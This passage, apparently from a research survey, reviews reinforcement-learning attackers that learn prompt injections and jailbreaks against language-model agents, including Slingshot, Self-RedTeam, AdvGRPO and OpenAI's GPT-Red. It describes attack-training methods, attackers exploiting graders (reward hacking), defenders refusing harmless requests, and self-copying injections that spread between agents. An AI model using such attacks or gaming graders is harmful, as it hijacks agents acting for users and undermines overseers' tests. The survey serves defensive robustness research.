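| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| *Tested on Terra* | | |
| Terra only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The attacker that continued training against Terra also did better on Luna, reaching 93.8% with ten attempts. These averages include the domain used for training. On the other two domains, the figures for Terra work out to about 13% for one attempt and 39% for ten, so most of what the attacker learned carried over to them.

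The choice of intermediate target model matters, because an attacker can become very good at beating GPT-4o-mini and still learn nothing useful against Luna. In the one example the paper compares across stages, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini openly contradicted the user's request, a tactic that robust models have learned to reject. The attackers trained on GPT-5-nano and its successors made the injected action look compatible with what the user wanted.

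Before each new stage, the team froze the attacker and checked whether it ever beat the next target. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, and in 6.1% of cases when it had ten tries. If all the cases had been equally hard, a 1.9% rate would have given at least one success in about 17% of cases, so the successes were concentrated in a few of them. Most groups were still uninformative, but the successes were enough to start learning, and training raised the ten-attempt rate on that domain from 6.1% to 58.3%.

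No control run had the same total amount of training without Luna, so some of the gain could come from training for longer. However, 1,800 failures in a row suggest that the shorter sequence was stuck.

The finished attacker also worked on six models it had never trained against. With ten attempts, its success rate on them was highest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (95.4%) and lowest for Gemini 3.6 Flash (21.8%). It was 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna and 87.1% on a Qwen model with SecOPD, a recent defence designed to withstand attackers that adapt. The rate was only 7.3% on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model of the GPT-5.6 family, which the team could not afford to train against. Letting the target reason for longer barely reduced the attacker's success rate, which on Terra fell from 48.4% at low reasoning effort to 43.6% at high.

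A defence can therefore look perfect because the attacker's training never got started. RL-Hammer scored 0% on Luna because its training failed, since attacks on the same model succeeded 87.5% of the time after a suitable first stage of training. The same caution applies to *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which describes a case where RL-Hammer succeeded against an undefended Llama model but failed against one with the paper's new defence. That defence may be strong, but one case against one attacker can't establish it.

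A success rate of zero is more convincing to a developer if the attacker can already beat slightly weaker models. A nonzero rate can also understate the risk. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded 35.5% of the time with ten attempts against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and further training raised this to 82.3%. Without more training, the improved attacker then succeeded 73.9% of the time against version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

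### Whether these attackers reason

Of the three, only RL-Hammer instructs its attacker to write out its reasoning, as a strategy that comes before the finished prompt. Only the prompt goes to the target. The format rule that Wen and colleagues describe applies to the prompt, so the attacker might have shortened or dropped its reasoning during training without losing reward. PISmith and *Climbing the Hill* ask only for the injection.

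None of the studies compares the same attacker with and without reasoning. Yin and colleagues came closest, unintentionally, when they reran RL-Hammer with their own instructions, which don't ask for reasoning. On InjecAgent, their version succeeded on 98% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B and 94% against GPT-4o-mini, the same rates as in the original paper.

This suggests that written reasoning contributed little, but the rerun also changed the attacker model and the InjecAgent instructions, which now gave the attacker a general approach to follow. That guidance may have replaced some of the attacker's own planning. Both targets were also so vulnerable that reasoning had little room to show a benefit. *Climbing the Hill* provides better evidence that an attacker can do without written reasoning. Its instructions gave no such approach, and a small model that wrote no reasoning still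 learned to attack much stronger models.

### Slingshot and the value of elaborate plans

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) studies a related attack in which the attacker talks directly to an agent instead of hiding text in a document. The attacker, Slingshot, tries to get the agent to use its tools in ways it would normally refuse. Slingshot is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no tools of its own, and its main target was a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. It is instructed to choose a strategy but not asked to write it down. As with the injection attacks on agents, a program checks whether the forbidden action took place.

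On 41 very hard held-out tasks, the untrained attacker succeeded on 1.7% of attempts, even with instructions on how to deceive the agent. After reinforcement learning without a cold start, it succeeded on 67.0%. With ten attempts per task, training raised the success rate from 15.0% to 80.4%.

Nellessen and Kachman trained Slingshot on 70 easier tasks, though, chosen because the untrained model already succeeded on 6% to 20% of attempts. The paper used groups of 16 attempts, so about 63% to 97% of groups would contain at least one success, depending on the task. Choosing easier tasks solved the problem that *Climbing the Hill* solved with easier targets. The team also built the training and test tasks by varying the same set of hand-written scenarios, so some held-out tasks were probably very similar to training tasks.

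The reward included partial credit from a language model that scored how coherent the attack was, whether or not it worked. Without this credit, success fell to 58.5%. This suggests that partial credit helped but wasn't essential, although the comparison is imperfect because one attacker trained on conversations and the other on single messages. One would expect this result when most training groups are already informative.

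The attacker learned to write short, blunt messages that resembled technical instructions more than conversation, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected it to learn complex social engineering. During training, an attacker allowed three messages reached a peak success rate of 77.4%, little better than the 73.1% reached by one allowed a single message. The multi-message attacker could write only 64 tokens at a time, which left little room for anything elaborate, but the single-message attacker could write up to 1,024 and still used only about 70. When the team removed a penalty for repetitive or garbled text, the messages often grew to the maximum length, mostly by repeating the same demand.

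The short attacks worked only on some models. Without retraining, Slingshot succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though an untrained attacker with no adversarial instructions already succeeded 40.7% of the time on Gemini. On Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, Slingshot succeeded at most 1% of the time, less often than an untrained attacker instructed to deceive.

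Slingshot's attacks succeeded 39.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, compared with 11.5% against the undefended Llama model it was built from. Meta-SecAlign-8B was trained to ignore instructions in a separate channel for outside data, but Slingshot's attacks arrived as user messages. A defence against indirect injection may therefore offer no protection when the attacker can message the agent directly.

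Slingshot shows that an attack does not have to be elaborate to work, at least on models with this kind of weakness. It is weaker evidence on whether planning helps an attacker find such a weakness. Slingshot found its short messages through 460 training steps of 256 attempts each, or nearly 118,000 attempts. An attacker that reasoned well might find the same messages in far fewer attempts, which would matter most against targets that are expensive to query or quick to ban accounts.

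## Self-RedTeam: attacker and defender trained together with private reasoning

Self-play trains the attacker and defender together, whereas the targets in the methods described so far did not learn from the attacks. An attack therefore stops earning reward once the defender learns to resist it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, which uses a single language model for both roles. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender responds to the rewritten version. Both write out their reasoning first, but each sees only the other's final text, and the judge doesn't read the reasoning either.

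### The game and its rewards

The training requests come from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and half of them are harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. A classifier then labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmfulness of its response and another for refusing correctly. If each is worth one point, the rewards are:

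| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |

On an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refused everything would average 1 point, while one that could tell them apart would average 2. This is why the attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious. The attacker scores higher when the defender refuses these requests, so the defender has to learn to judge what a request asks for and not just how it sounds.

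Two other rewards are separate from this contest. Both sides earn one for separating their reasoning from their final text. The attacker earns the other if its rewritten request keeps the original's label, harmful or harmless. Without this second reward, the attacker could gain by turning a harmless request into a harmful one that the defender then answered. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, only about half of its rewrites kept their label by the end of training, despite this reward.

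The judge checks whether the defender refuses a harmless request, but not how good its answer is. Training lowered the first model's win rate on a general chat benchmark from 19.2% to 10.5%. Mixing in fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers raised it to 16.3%.

### The safety guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof uses a simplified game with one reward:

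$$\min_{\text{attacker}}\;\max_{\text{defender}}\;\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. An unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal always counts as safe.

Suppose the defender responded unsafely to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender's average score to −1. But the defender could raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this could not be an equilibrium.

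As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. Also, "safe" means only that the judge scores the response as safe. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), a later method of this kind, points out another limit. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the theorem guarantees only that the average score for each prompt is not negative. On a prompt that the attacker never uses, a defender could in principle respond unsafely half the time if its other responses scored 1.

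Wen and colleagues prove that every response is safe, but they come close to assuming this conclusion when they suppose that the defender gives its best response to every possible prompt, including those that never come up in training.

The theorem also fits the actual training less well than the paper suggests. To apply the theorem to training, Liu and colleagues treat the other goals as constraints, one of which is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. But the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, which this constraint rules out. The argument would need a permitted defender that is safe on every prompt. Such a defender would always have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and jailbreaks work because models cannot do this reliably.

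### Self-play compared with fixed opponents

Self-play kept the attacks varied. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known strategies. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one strategy for 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used its most common strategy for 29.8%. Measured by embedding distance, the self-play attacks were 21.8% more varied than the fixed-defender attacker's, but only 4.1% more varied than the untrained model's. Self-play therefore seems mainly to have prevented mode collapse, without adding much variety.

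The table uses WildJailbreak's test prompts to compare training the defender alongside the attacker with training it on a fixed set of requests. Each cell gives the attack success rate on disguised harmful requests, followed by the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the defender answered. None of these versions includes the extra fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Fixed requests | Self-play, no reasoning | Self-play, private reasoning |
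|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68% / 97% | 32% / 89% | 51% / 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% / 99% | 37% / 95% | 32% / 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% / 95% | 2% / 53% | 14% / 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 70% / 94% | 6% / 47% | 54% / 92% |

Self-play with reasoning cut the attack success rate by 16 to 28 percentage points compared with training on fixed requests, but the defenders answered 2 to 10 points fewer harmless requests. The paper describes the fixed data as attacks, but the training requests it lists are undisguised. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on any disguised requests, not from self-play itself. Self-play also used 50% more training examples and took 44% to 48% longer.

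By the end of training, the defender responded harmlessly to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, but other attacks still worked. Wen and colleagues tested the published Qwen2.5-7B defender against AutoDAN-Turbo, the strategy-library method that Jailbreak-R1 was also compared with. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 67% of the time, down from 75% on the original model. The defender's resistance was therefore much narrower than the theorem describes. Training the attacker against many defenders at once, as in *GPT-Red* (2026), is one way to widen the range of attacks that a defender learns to resist.

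### One model in both roles

Using one model for both roles saves memory, and Liu and colleagues argue that it lets the model find and correct its own weaknesses. But the roles can interfere with each other. When training started from the standard Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is not a safe defender. Their method, AdvGame, therefore trains two separate models. They also argue against making one side's gain always the other's loss, because the attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request when the defender complies, and on a harmless one when the defender avoids answering. Gibberish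 counts as neither, so causing it doesn't help the attacker.

### Removing the private reasoning

The last two columns of the table compare self-play with and without reasoning. On both Llama models, the versions without reasoning were much harder to attack but refused about half of the harmless requests. Reasoning restored most of those answers but made the models much easier to attack, especially the one with its refusals removed, where attack success rose from 6% to 54%. On Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning made little difference to refusals and slightly improved robustness. Reasoning also lowered the general chat win rate on all four models, by 3 to 11 points.

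Private reasoning made the attacks 45.3% more varied by embedding distance, and the attacker without it produced the least varied attacks of all the versions. Liu and colleagues did not sort that attacker's prompts by strategy, so part of the difference could be in wording or subject matter rather than strategy.

The experiment removed reasoning from both roles at once, so it can't show which role's reasoning mattered. No version let one role read the other's reasoning, so the experiment tests the effect of reasoning but not the effect of keeping it private.

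*MAGIC* comes closer to separating the roles. It trains two Qwen2.5-7B models, an attacker and a defender. Normally only the attacker reasons, after a cold start. Wen and colleagues changed one side at a time. The last column shows results on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Version | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless answered, XSTest |
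|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20% | 97% | 95% |
| Attacker with no attack training or reasoning | 8% | 88% | 89% |
| Attacker frozen after the cold start | 13% | 92% | 81% |
| Defender also reasons | 14% | 90% | 70% |

Every change made the defender harder to attack but more likely to refuse harmless requests. Training against a capable attacker that keeps learning seems to have made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but not more robust to attacks. The defender refused more often when it also reasoned, so the attacker's reasoning may have reduced refusals in Self-RedTeam. The evidence for this is weak, because Self-RedTeam's reasoning hardly changed refusals on the same Qwen model.

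### AdvGRPO: separate scores for the prompt and the result

*Learning to Attack and Defend* presents AdvGRPO, a method that Microsoft researchers released in June 2026. They first trained attackers against GPT-4.1, then trained some of them alongside a defender, updating each side in turn. GPT-4.1 was also the judge. It scored the target's response and the attacker's prompt separately:

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(h+d)}{200} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{P} = \frac{f\,(s+c)}{200}$$

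Each score in the formulas runs from 0 to 10. For the response, $a$ measures how closely it addresses the attack goal, $h$ its harmfulness and $d$ its level of detail. For the prompt, $f$ measures faithfulness to the goal, $s$ how well it follows the assigned strategy and $c$ its coherence. Because of the multiplication, an off-topic response or prompt earns nothing. But a detailed, on-topic response with no harmful content still earns 0.5, so $\mathcal{A}$ gives partial credit for failed attacks, much as Reason2Attack's reward did.

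Reasoning attackers have a third score, built the same way, for reasoning that is concise, faithful to the goal and committed to the attack. Reasoning that isn't committed to the attack scores zero. The team added this score because safety-trained reasoning models often abandoned the attack while reasoning. The prompt and reasoning scores each have half the weight of the attack score.

AdvGRPO standardises each score within its group before summing them, then standardises the total across the batch. Suppose four prompts have attack scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and prompt scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. Under ordinary GRPO, the weighted sums give advantages of −1.05, −0.95, 0.95 and 1.05, so prompt quality barely affects the advantages. Standardising first gives totals of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 before the final rescaling. Standardising each score can also amplify chance differences, as with Reason2Attack's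 similarity scores.

When every attack fails, the prompt score can still teach the attacker to write a well-formed attack, but not which attacks work.

The team tested the attackers on HarmBench in conversations of up to five messages. The last column shows the average result on three models that the attackers had not trained against.

| Attacker | GPT-4.1, before training | GPT-4.1, after training | Other models, after training |
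|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 29.0% | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one message with reasoning | 0.5% | 71.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one message | 33.0% | 79.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversation | 37.0% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, conversation | 60.0% | 91.0% | 85.5% |

The reasoning attacker improved the most, by 70.5 points, but largely because it had refused to attack at the start. After training, it scored between the smaller and larger single-message attackers that didn't reason. Of these three attackers, it did best on two of the unfamiliar models and worst on the third. Attacking through conversation helped much more than reasoning, although the conversational attackers also had further training and more chances to succeed.

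AdvGRPO trained its defender alongside single-message attackers that did not use reasoning. The defender earned $1-\mathcal{A}$ on attacks. On harmless requests, it was scored for relevance and detail, so avoiding a refusal was not enough. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time against the defender trained with the 7B attacker and 21.2% against the one trained with the 14B attacker, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for AdvGame. Self-RedTeam's defender answered 98.4% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the two AdvGRPO defenders answered 95.6% and 88.8%. This fits the difference in training, because AdvGRPO's attacker, unlike Self-RedTeam's, never rewrites harmless requests.

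AdvGRPO's attackers also suffered mode collapse, and most attacks used the same kind of fictional framing. An entropy bonus modelled on PISmith's raised embedding diversity only from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered attack success from 84% to 73%. A stronger bonus made the output incoherent. As with RL-Hammer's variety rewards, the changes were mostly superficial.

### Whether reasoning makes a better attacker

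These comparisons are weak evidence that reasoning makes an attack more likely to succeed. AdvGRPO is the only one of the three methods whose reasoning and non-reasoning attackers faced the same targets, but the reasoning attacker was a newer model of a different size and was trained with an extra reward term. In Self-RedTeam, both attackers started from the same model, but each trained against a different defender, so their success rates in training depend as much on the defenders as on the attackers. *MAGIC* removed the attacker's reasoning and its attack training together, then measured the effect on the defender.

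The closest match is still the test Guo and colleagues ran before reinforcement learning, in which reasoning helped the same model only after fine-tuning. There is better evidence that reasoning makes attacks more varied, because Self-RedTeam at least held the starting model and training requests constant.

Compute and output length were not equal either. AdvGRPO's single-message attackers all trained for 200 steps with eight attempts per goal, but the reasoning attacker also had to generate its reasoning. Self-RedTeam set the same maximum length for both versions, but they may still have written different amounts. An attacker that skips the reasoning could use the saved tokens for another attempt. If attempts were independent, a second one would raise a 70% success rate to 91%, and that 21-point gain is larger than any advantage reasoning showed in AdvGRPO's results.

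## GPT-Red: self-play at the scale of a frontier laboratory

Self-RedTeam trained small open models, whereas OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, applies self-play to a frontier model and concentrates on prompt injection. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The *GPT-Red* paper describes this as the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI keeps the attacker in-house and uses its attacks to train the models it releases, beginning with GPT-5.6.

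Before GPT-Red, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train another attacker, which looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Weaker precursors of GPT-Red also supplied attacks for training earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the GPT-Red paper and with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*.

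### One round of training

Most of the scenarios are tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models useful skills, such as searching the web, handling email or editing code. The team turned them into contests by letting the attacker change something that the defender reads along the way. A round of training on indirect injection has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task and one defender from a varied population.
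2. It picks a place where the defender will read outside material, such as a search result, an email or a file, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send (simulated) private data elsewhere.
3. The attacker writes drafts, tests them on the defender and submits one.
4. Programs and language models check that the submitted attack is valid.
5. The training program discards the test runs, puts the attack in its place and lets the defender carry on with the task from there.
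6. It scores both sides.
7. It updates both models.

In the third step, the attacker works much as a human tester would. It saves a draft to a file, then uses a tool to run the defender on it. The tool returns what the defender did, feedback from judge models and often the probability the defender assigned to each token. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. An outsider attacking a commercial service usually gets much less information.

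Testing drafts makes the reward less sparse. Suppose one draft in 100 works reliably against a given defender. An attacker that has to submit its first draft earns a reward in 1% of rounds, while one that can test 50 independent drafts finds a working one in about 40%. The defender runs again on the submitted attack, so a draft that worked once by luck may still earn nothing.

The team also used a fixed model with no attack training as the attacker in an experiment on direct injections. It succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it made the same number of separate attempts, and the difference was largest when it had many attempts. AdvGRPO's results left open whether an attacker should use its compute for reasoning or for extra attempts. This experiment supports attempts that build on one another, but it doesn't separate the value of reasoning from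 the value of seeing the defender's responses.

OpenAI started both the attacker and the defender from models that already reasoned well, and the paper describes no initial fine-tuning on worked examples of attacks. It also does not compare the attacker with one that skips the reasoning, so GPT-Red adds little evidence about what a chain of thought contributes.

### Rewards and checks

In an indirect injection, the attacker earns its reward if the attack is valid and the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns its reward only if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. This gives it no reason to abandon its work whenever it sees something odd, which would make it hard to hijack but useless. As in AdvGame, the game is not zero-sum, because neither side earns its reward if the defender resists the attack but fails at the task.

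Direct injections are simpler to score. A higher-priority message sets a rule, such as never revealing a certain number, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message. A program then checks whether the defender followed the rule. Often one side's gain is the other's loss.

An invalid attack receives zero reward. Otherwise the attacker could win by changing things a real attacker could not reach, such as the user's instruction file or how a search tool works. Some checks also require an attack to match the format of the tool's normal output or to stay under a length limit. When the attacker replaces an image the defender will read, the new image must keep the facts that the user's task depends on. Without that condition, the defender could lose reward for failing a task that had become impossible.

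For jailbreaks, a judge uses a rubric to score how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is trained to raise this score, and the defender to lower it by refusing or answering safely. But graded scores can reward answers that only look harmful.

The team added two filters to prevent this kind of reward hacking. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would score as harmful without giving the user anything new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation, since an attack that no user would write is of little use for training.

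Attackers in the project still found ways to exploit the scoring. In one example, the defender was forbidden to use certain symbols, and a harmless request to answer in another language made the checking program record a violation. The paper describes such exploits as common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company later revised the grading of its direct injection tasks to remove ambiguities and make the grader harder to exploit.

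### Why many defenders helped

In preliminary self-play experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training the defender too was therefore not always enough to prevent mode collapse, although it had worked well in Self-RedTeam. Training only the attacker made collapse more likely. The attacker also became good at beating the defender it trained against but did less well against others.

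A larger population of defenders helps because no single attack beats them all. Suppose there are three defenders, each vulnerable to a different kind of attack. An attacker that always uses the same kind wins a third of its rounds. An attacker that tests a draft of each kind before submitting can win every round, so training rewards it for continuing to use all three. If it could not test drafts, it could not tell which defender it faced, and no mixture of attacks would win more than a third of rounds on average.

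Variety therefore comes from the task, without a diversity term like Jailbreak-R1's. This may be more robust, since RL-Hammer's attacker earned its diversity rewards by making superficial changes to one strategy.

To test the idea, the team trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Some failed, which the team took as a sign that GPT-Red had tailored its attacks to each defender. But an attack can also fail on another defender because that defender is more robust in general. Self-RedTeam's count of attacks per strategy was more direct evidence of variety. For the finished GPT-Red, the team relied on their own reading of the attacks, which they found very diverse even within a single scenario.

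The mixed population probably helped with sparse rewards too. It included older models as well as GPT-5.5, so the attacker could earn rewards from the weaker models while the strongest still resisted most attacks. *Climbing the Hill* achieved the same thing by training against a series of intermediate targets.

Another risk of self-play is that the attacker forgets old attacks as it learns new ones. In a smaller experiment, the team saved copies of both sides during training and matched them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every copy of the defender, including the early copies. Simple attempts to override the defender's instructions appeared early in training, and more complex attacks emerged once the defender had learned to resist the simple ones.

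### GPT-Red compared with people and with GPT-5.5

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios and goals that differed from those in its training by rebuilding the tasks from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. The target was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

The untrained GPT-5.5 is a useful baseline because GPT-Red started from it. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests. GPT-Red also tended to run more tests.

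Part of the difference between 84% and 13% therefore comes from testing drafts, which also helps an untrained model. The comparison with GPT-5.5 using the same tool is a fairer measure of what the training added. The announcement also doesn't say how many attempts the 84% and 13% are based on.

The paper warns that GPT-Red is not universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. This test could not have revealed such a weakness, because OpenAI fixed the scenarios, the goals and the place for each attack in advance. A person attacking a real product can look for an entry point that the test's designers did not think of.

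### The vending machine and the coding agent

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live AI agent that runs a vending machine business in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation, then sent its attack to the real agent. It met all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The result shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real system. However, the simulation closely matched the real agent, and an outside attacker would first have to build such a simulation.

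In a second test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. Both worked through ten tasks with the same tools and could apply what they learned on one task to the next. Each made three separate runs. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

This test accounted for the number of tokens the two used, so GPT-Red's lead wasn't just due to using more compute. But ten tasks against one small model are not much evidence.

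### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections in the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It then measured the models' robustness in several ways. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results of GPT-Red's indirect attacks on each model, and OpenAI's documents give the rest. The table converts all the results to the share of attacks that succeeded.

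| Test | Attacks | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | New ones from GPT-Red | 0.05% (Sol) |
| Indirect injections, replicated competition | New ones from GPT-Red | 3.77% (Sol), 3.32% (Terra), 2.94% (Luna) |
| Indirect injections, original competition | Written by people | 0% |
| Imitations of the target's own reasoning | Stored, from a specialised attacker | 4.1% |
| Search and function calling | Stored, known attacks | 9.0% (Sol), 5.4% (Terra), 10.3% (Luna) |
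| Deliberately hard held-out sets | Stored, excluded from training | 11% to just under 50% |

The fourth row shows the largest improvement. An early version of GPT-Red found that models could mistake text written in the style of their reasoning for their own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also reports that, on its hardest direct injection benchmark, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

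These comparisons don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways. OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which the team trained copies of a smaller defender against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The copy trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust, as tested on direct injections that it had not trained on.

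A model can also become more robust by refusing more requests, as happened in some versions of Self-RedTeam. OpenAI tested for this and reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and did not reject legitimate requests by default. The announcement gives no figures for these tests, so readers cannot compare any side effects with those of the smaller methods.

The gains did not clearly extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in a multi-turn test. GPT-Red had received less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images than on text injections, so the result doesn't show whether more of the same training would help.

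### Why the success rates differ so much

For the first two rows of the table, OpenAI divides successful attacks by total queries to the defender, so every failed draft lowers the success rate. The deliberately hard sets leave out most of these failures. For one of them, the researchers ran GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.

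Such a selection can have a large effect. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts against an old model and 40 succeed. Against a new model, 10 of those 40 still succeed and all the others fail. The attack success rate on the new model is 1% over all the attempts but 25% over the 40 that worked before.

Other held-out sets used unfamiliar tasks. The team withheld one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and withheld agentic coding entirely. A model that still resists most attacks there has learned more than a list of known attacks. Some test cases also had wrong labels or ambiguous grading, so even a perfectly robust model might not score 100%. Some of the remaining failures are therefore noise, though OpenAI does not say what share.

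It is harder to explain why direct injections succeeded less often than indirect ones. A direct attack arrives in a message marked as low priority, while an indirect attack sits inside material the agent needs for its work, so the agent has to use some of the text and ignore the rest. The test tasks for direct attacks also resembled those in training. Either difference could explain the result, and OpenAI's tests do not separate them.

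The competition results also can't be compared directly, because GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which it found a working attack, while the figures below 4% for GPT-5.6 are shares of attempts. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% success rate would give at least one success in 32% of cases after ten attempts and 54% after 20. The true figures are probably lower, because some scenarios are harder than others, but the improvement is still smaller than a fall from 84% to 4% would suggest. However, OpenAI tested the models without the extra safeguards its products have, so attacks on the products may succeed less often.

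Stored attacks can make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000 on an older test that used known attacks hidden in connected services such as email, yet GPT-Red could break the model. None of the human attacks from the competition worked on GPT-5.6, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success, but GPT-Red found attacks that did work in the same kind of scenario.

Even GPT-Red is an attacker that GPT-5.6 had trained against. GPT-Red could adapt its drafts during a test, but it had not learned from GPT-5.6 over many rounds, because it finished its own training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. The small attacker in *Climbing the Hill* had trained directly on GPT-5.6 models. It succeeded on 66.3% of single attempts against Luna and 18.3% against Terra, compared with about 3% for GPT-Red on both.

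The two sets of tests also rank the models differently. Luna was the most robust of the three against GPT-Red, but against the small attacker it was the least robust and Sol was the most. Some of this difference may come from the benchmarks, which used different tasks. Even so, a low success rate for GPT-Red doesn't mean that a new attacker would also have a low success rate.

OpenAI expects the process to sustain itself, because each more robust model is a better opponent for training the next attacker. Sparse rewards could slow this down. If 0.05% of attempts succeed, a group of eight independent attempts contains a success only 0.4% of the time. Testing drafts and keeping weaker defenders in the population should both help, but the paper reports no results yet for an attacker trained against GPT-5.6.

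### Injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found prompt injections that make an agent do something harmful and copy the injection into its output, such as a file or an email. Another agent that read the output could then do the same, so the injection could spread like a computer worm. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the finding to 27 June and notes that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. The published examples show one agent reproducing an injection, but not an injection passing along a chain of agents.

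According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report that quotes OpenAI's post at length, the researchers gave the attacker the usual kind of GPT-Red goal but added the condition that the target must repeat the injection where others could read it. A GPT-Red-style attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks against a target also based on GPT-5.4-mini. In a third case, involving the workplace chat service Slack, GPT-5.5 running as a coding agent found an attack on GPT-5.5 without specialised attack training.

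Whether such an injection would spread depends on two quantities. If each affected agent passes it to $m$ others, and each of those copies it with probability $p$, the number of affected agents grows when

$$m \times p > 1$$

If the copying probability were one in ten, for example, each agent would have to reach more than ten others. The success rates in the table can't be used as estimates of $p$, because they include failed drafts, whereas an injection that spreads has already worked at least once. It would probably keep working on agents built on the same model.

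OpenAI has made self-copying one of GPT-Red's training goals so that future models encounter such attacks before release, which should reduce $p$. Limiting which agents can send messages or change shared files would reduce $m$. Cross reports that outside commentators recommend such limits because they doubt that training will be enough.

### Results for GPT-6

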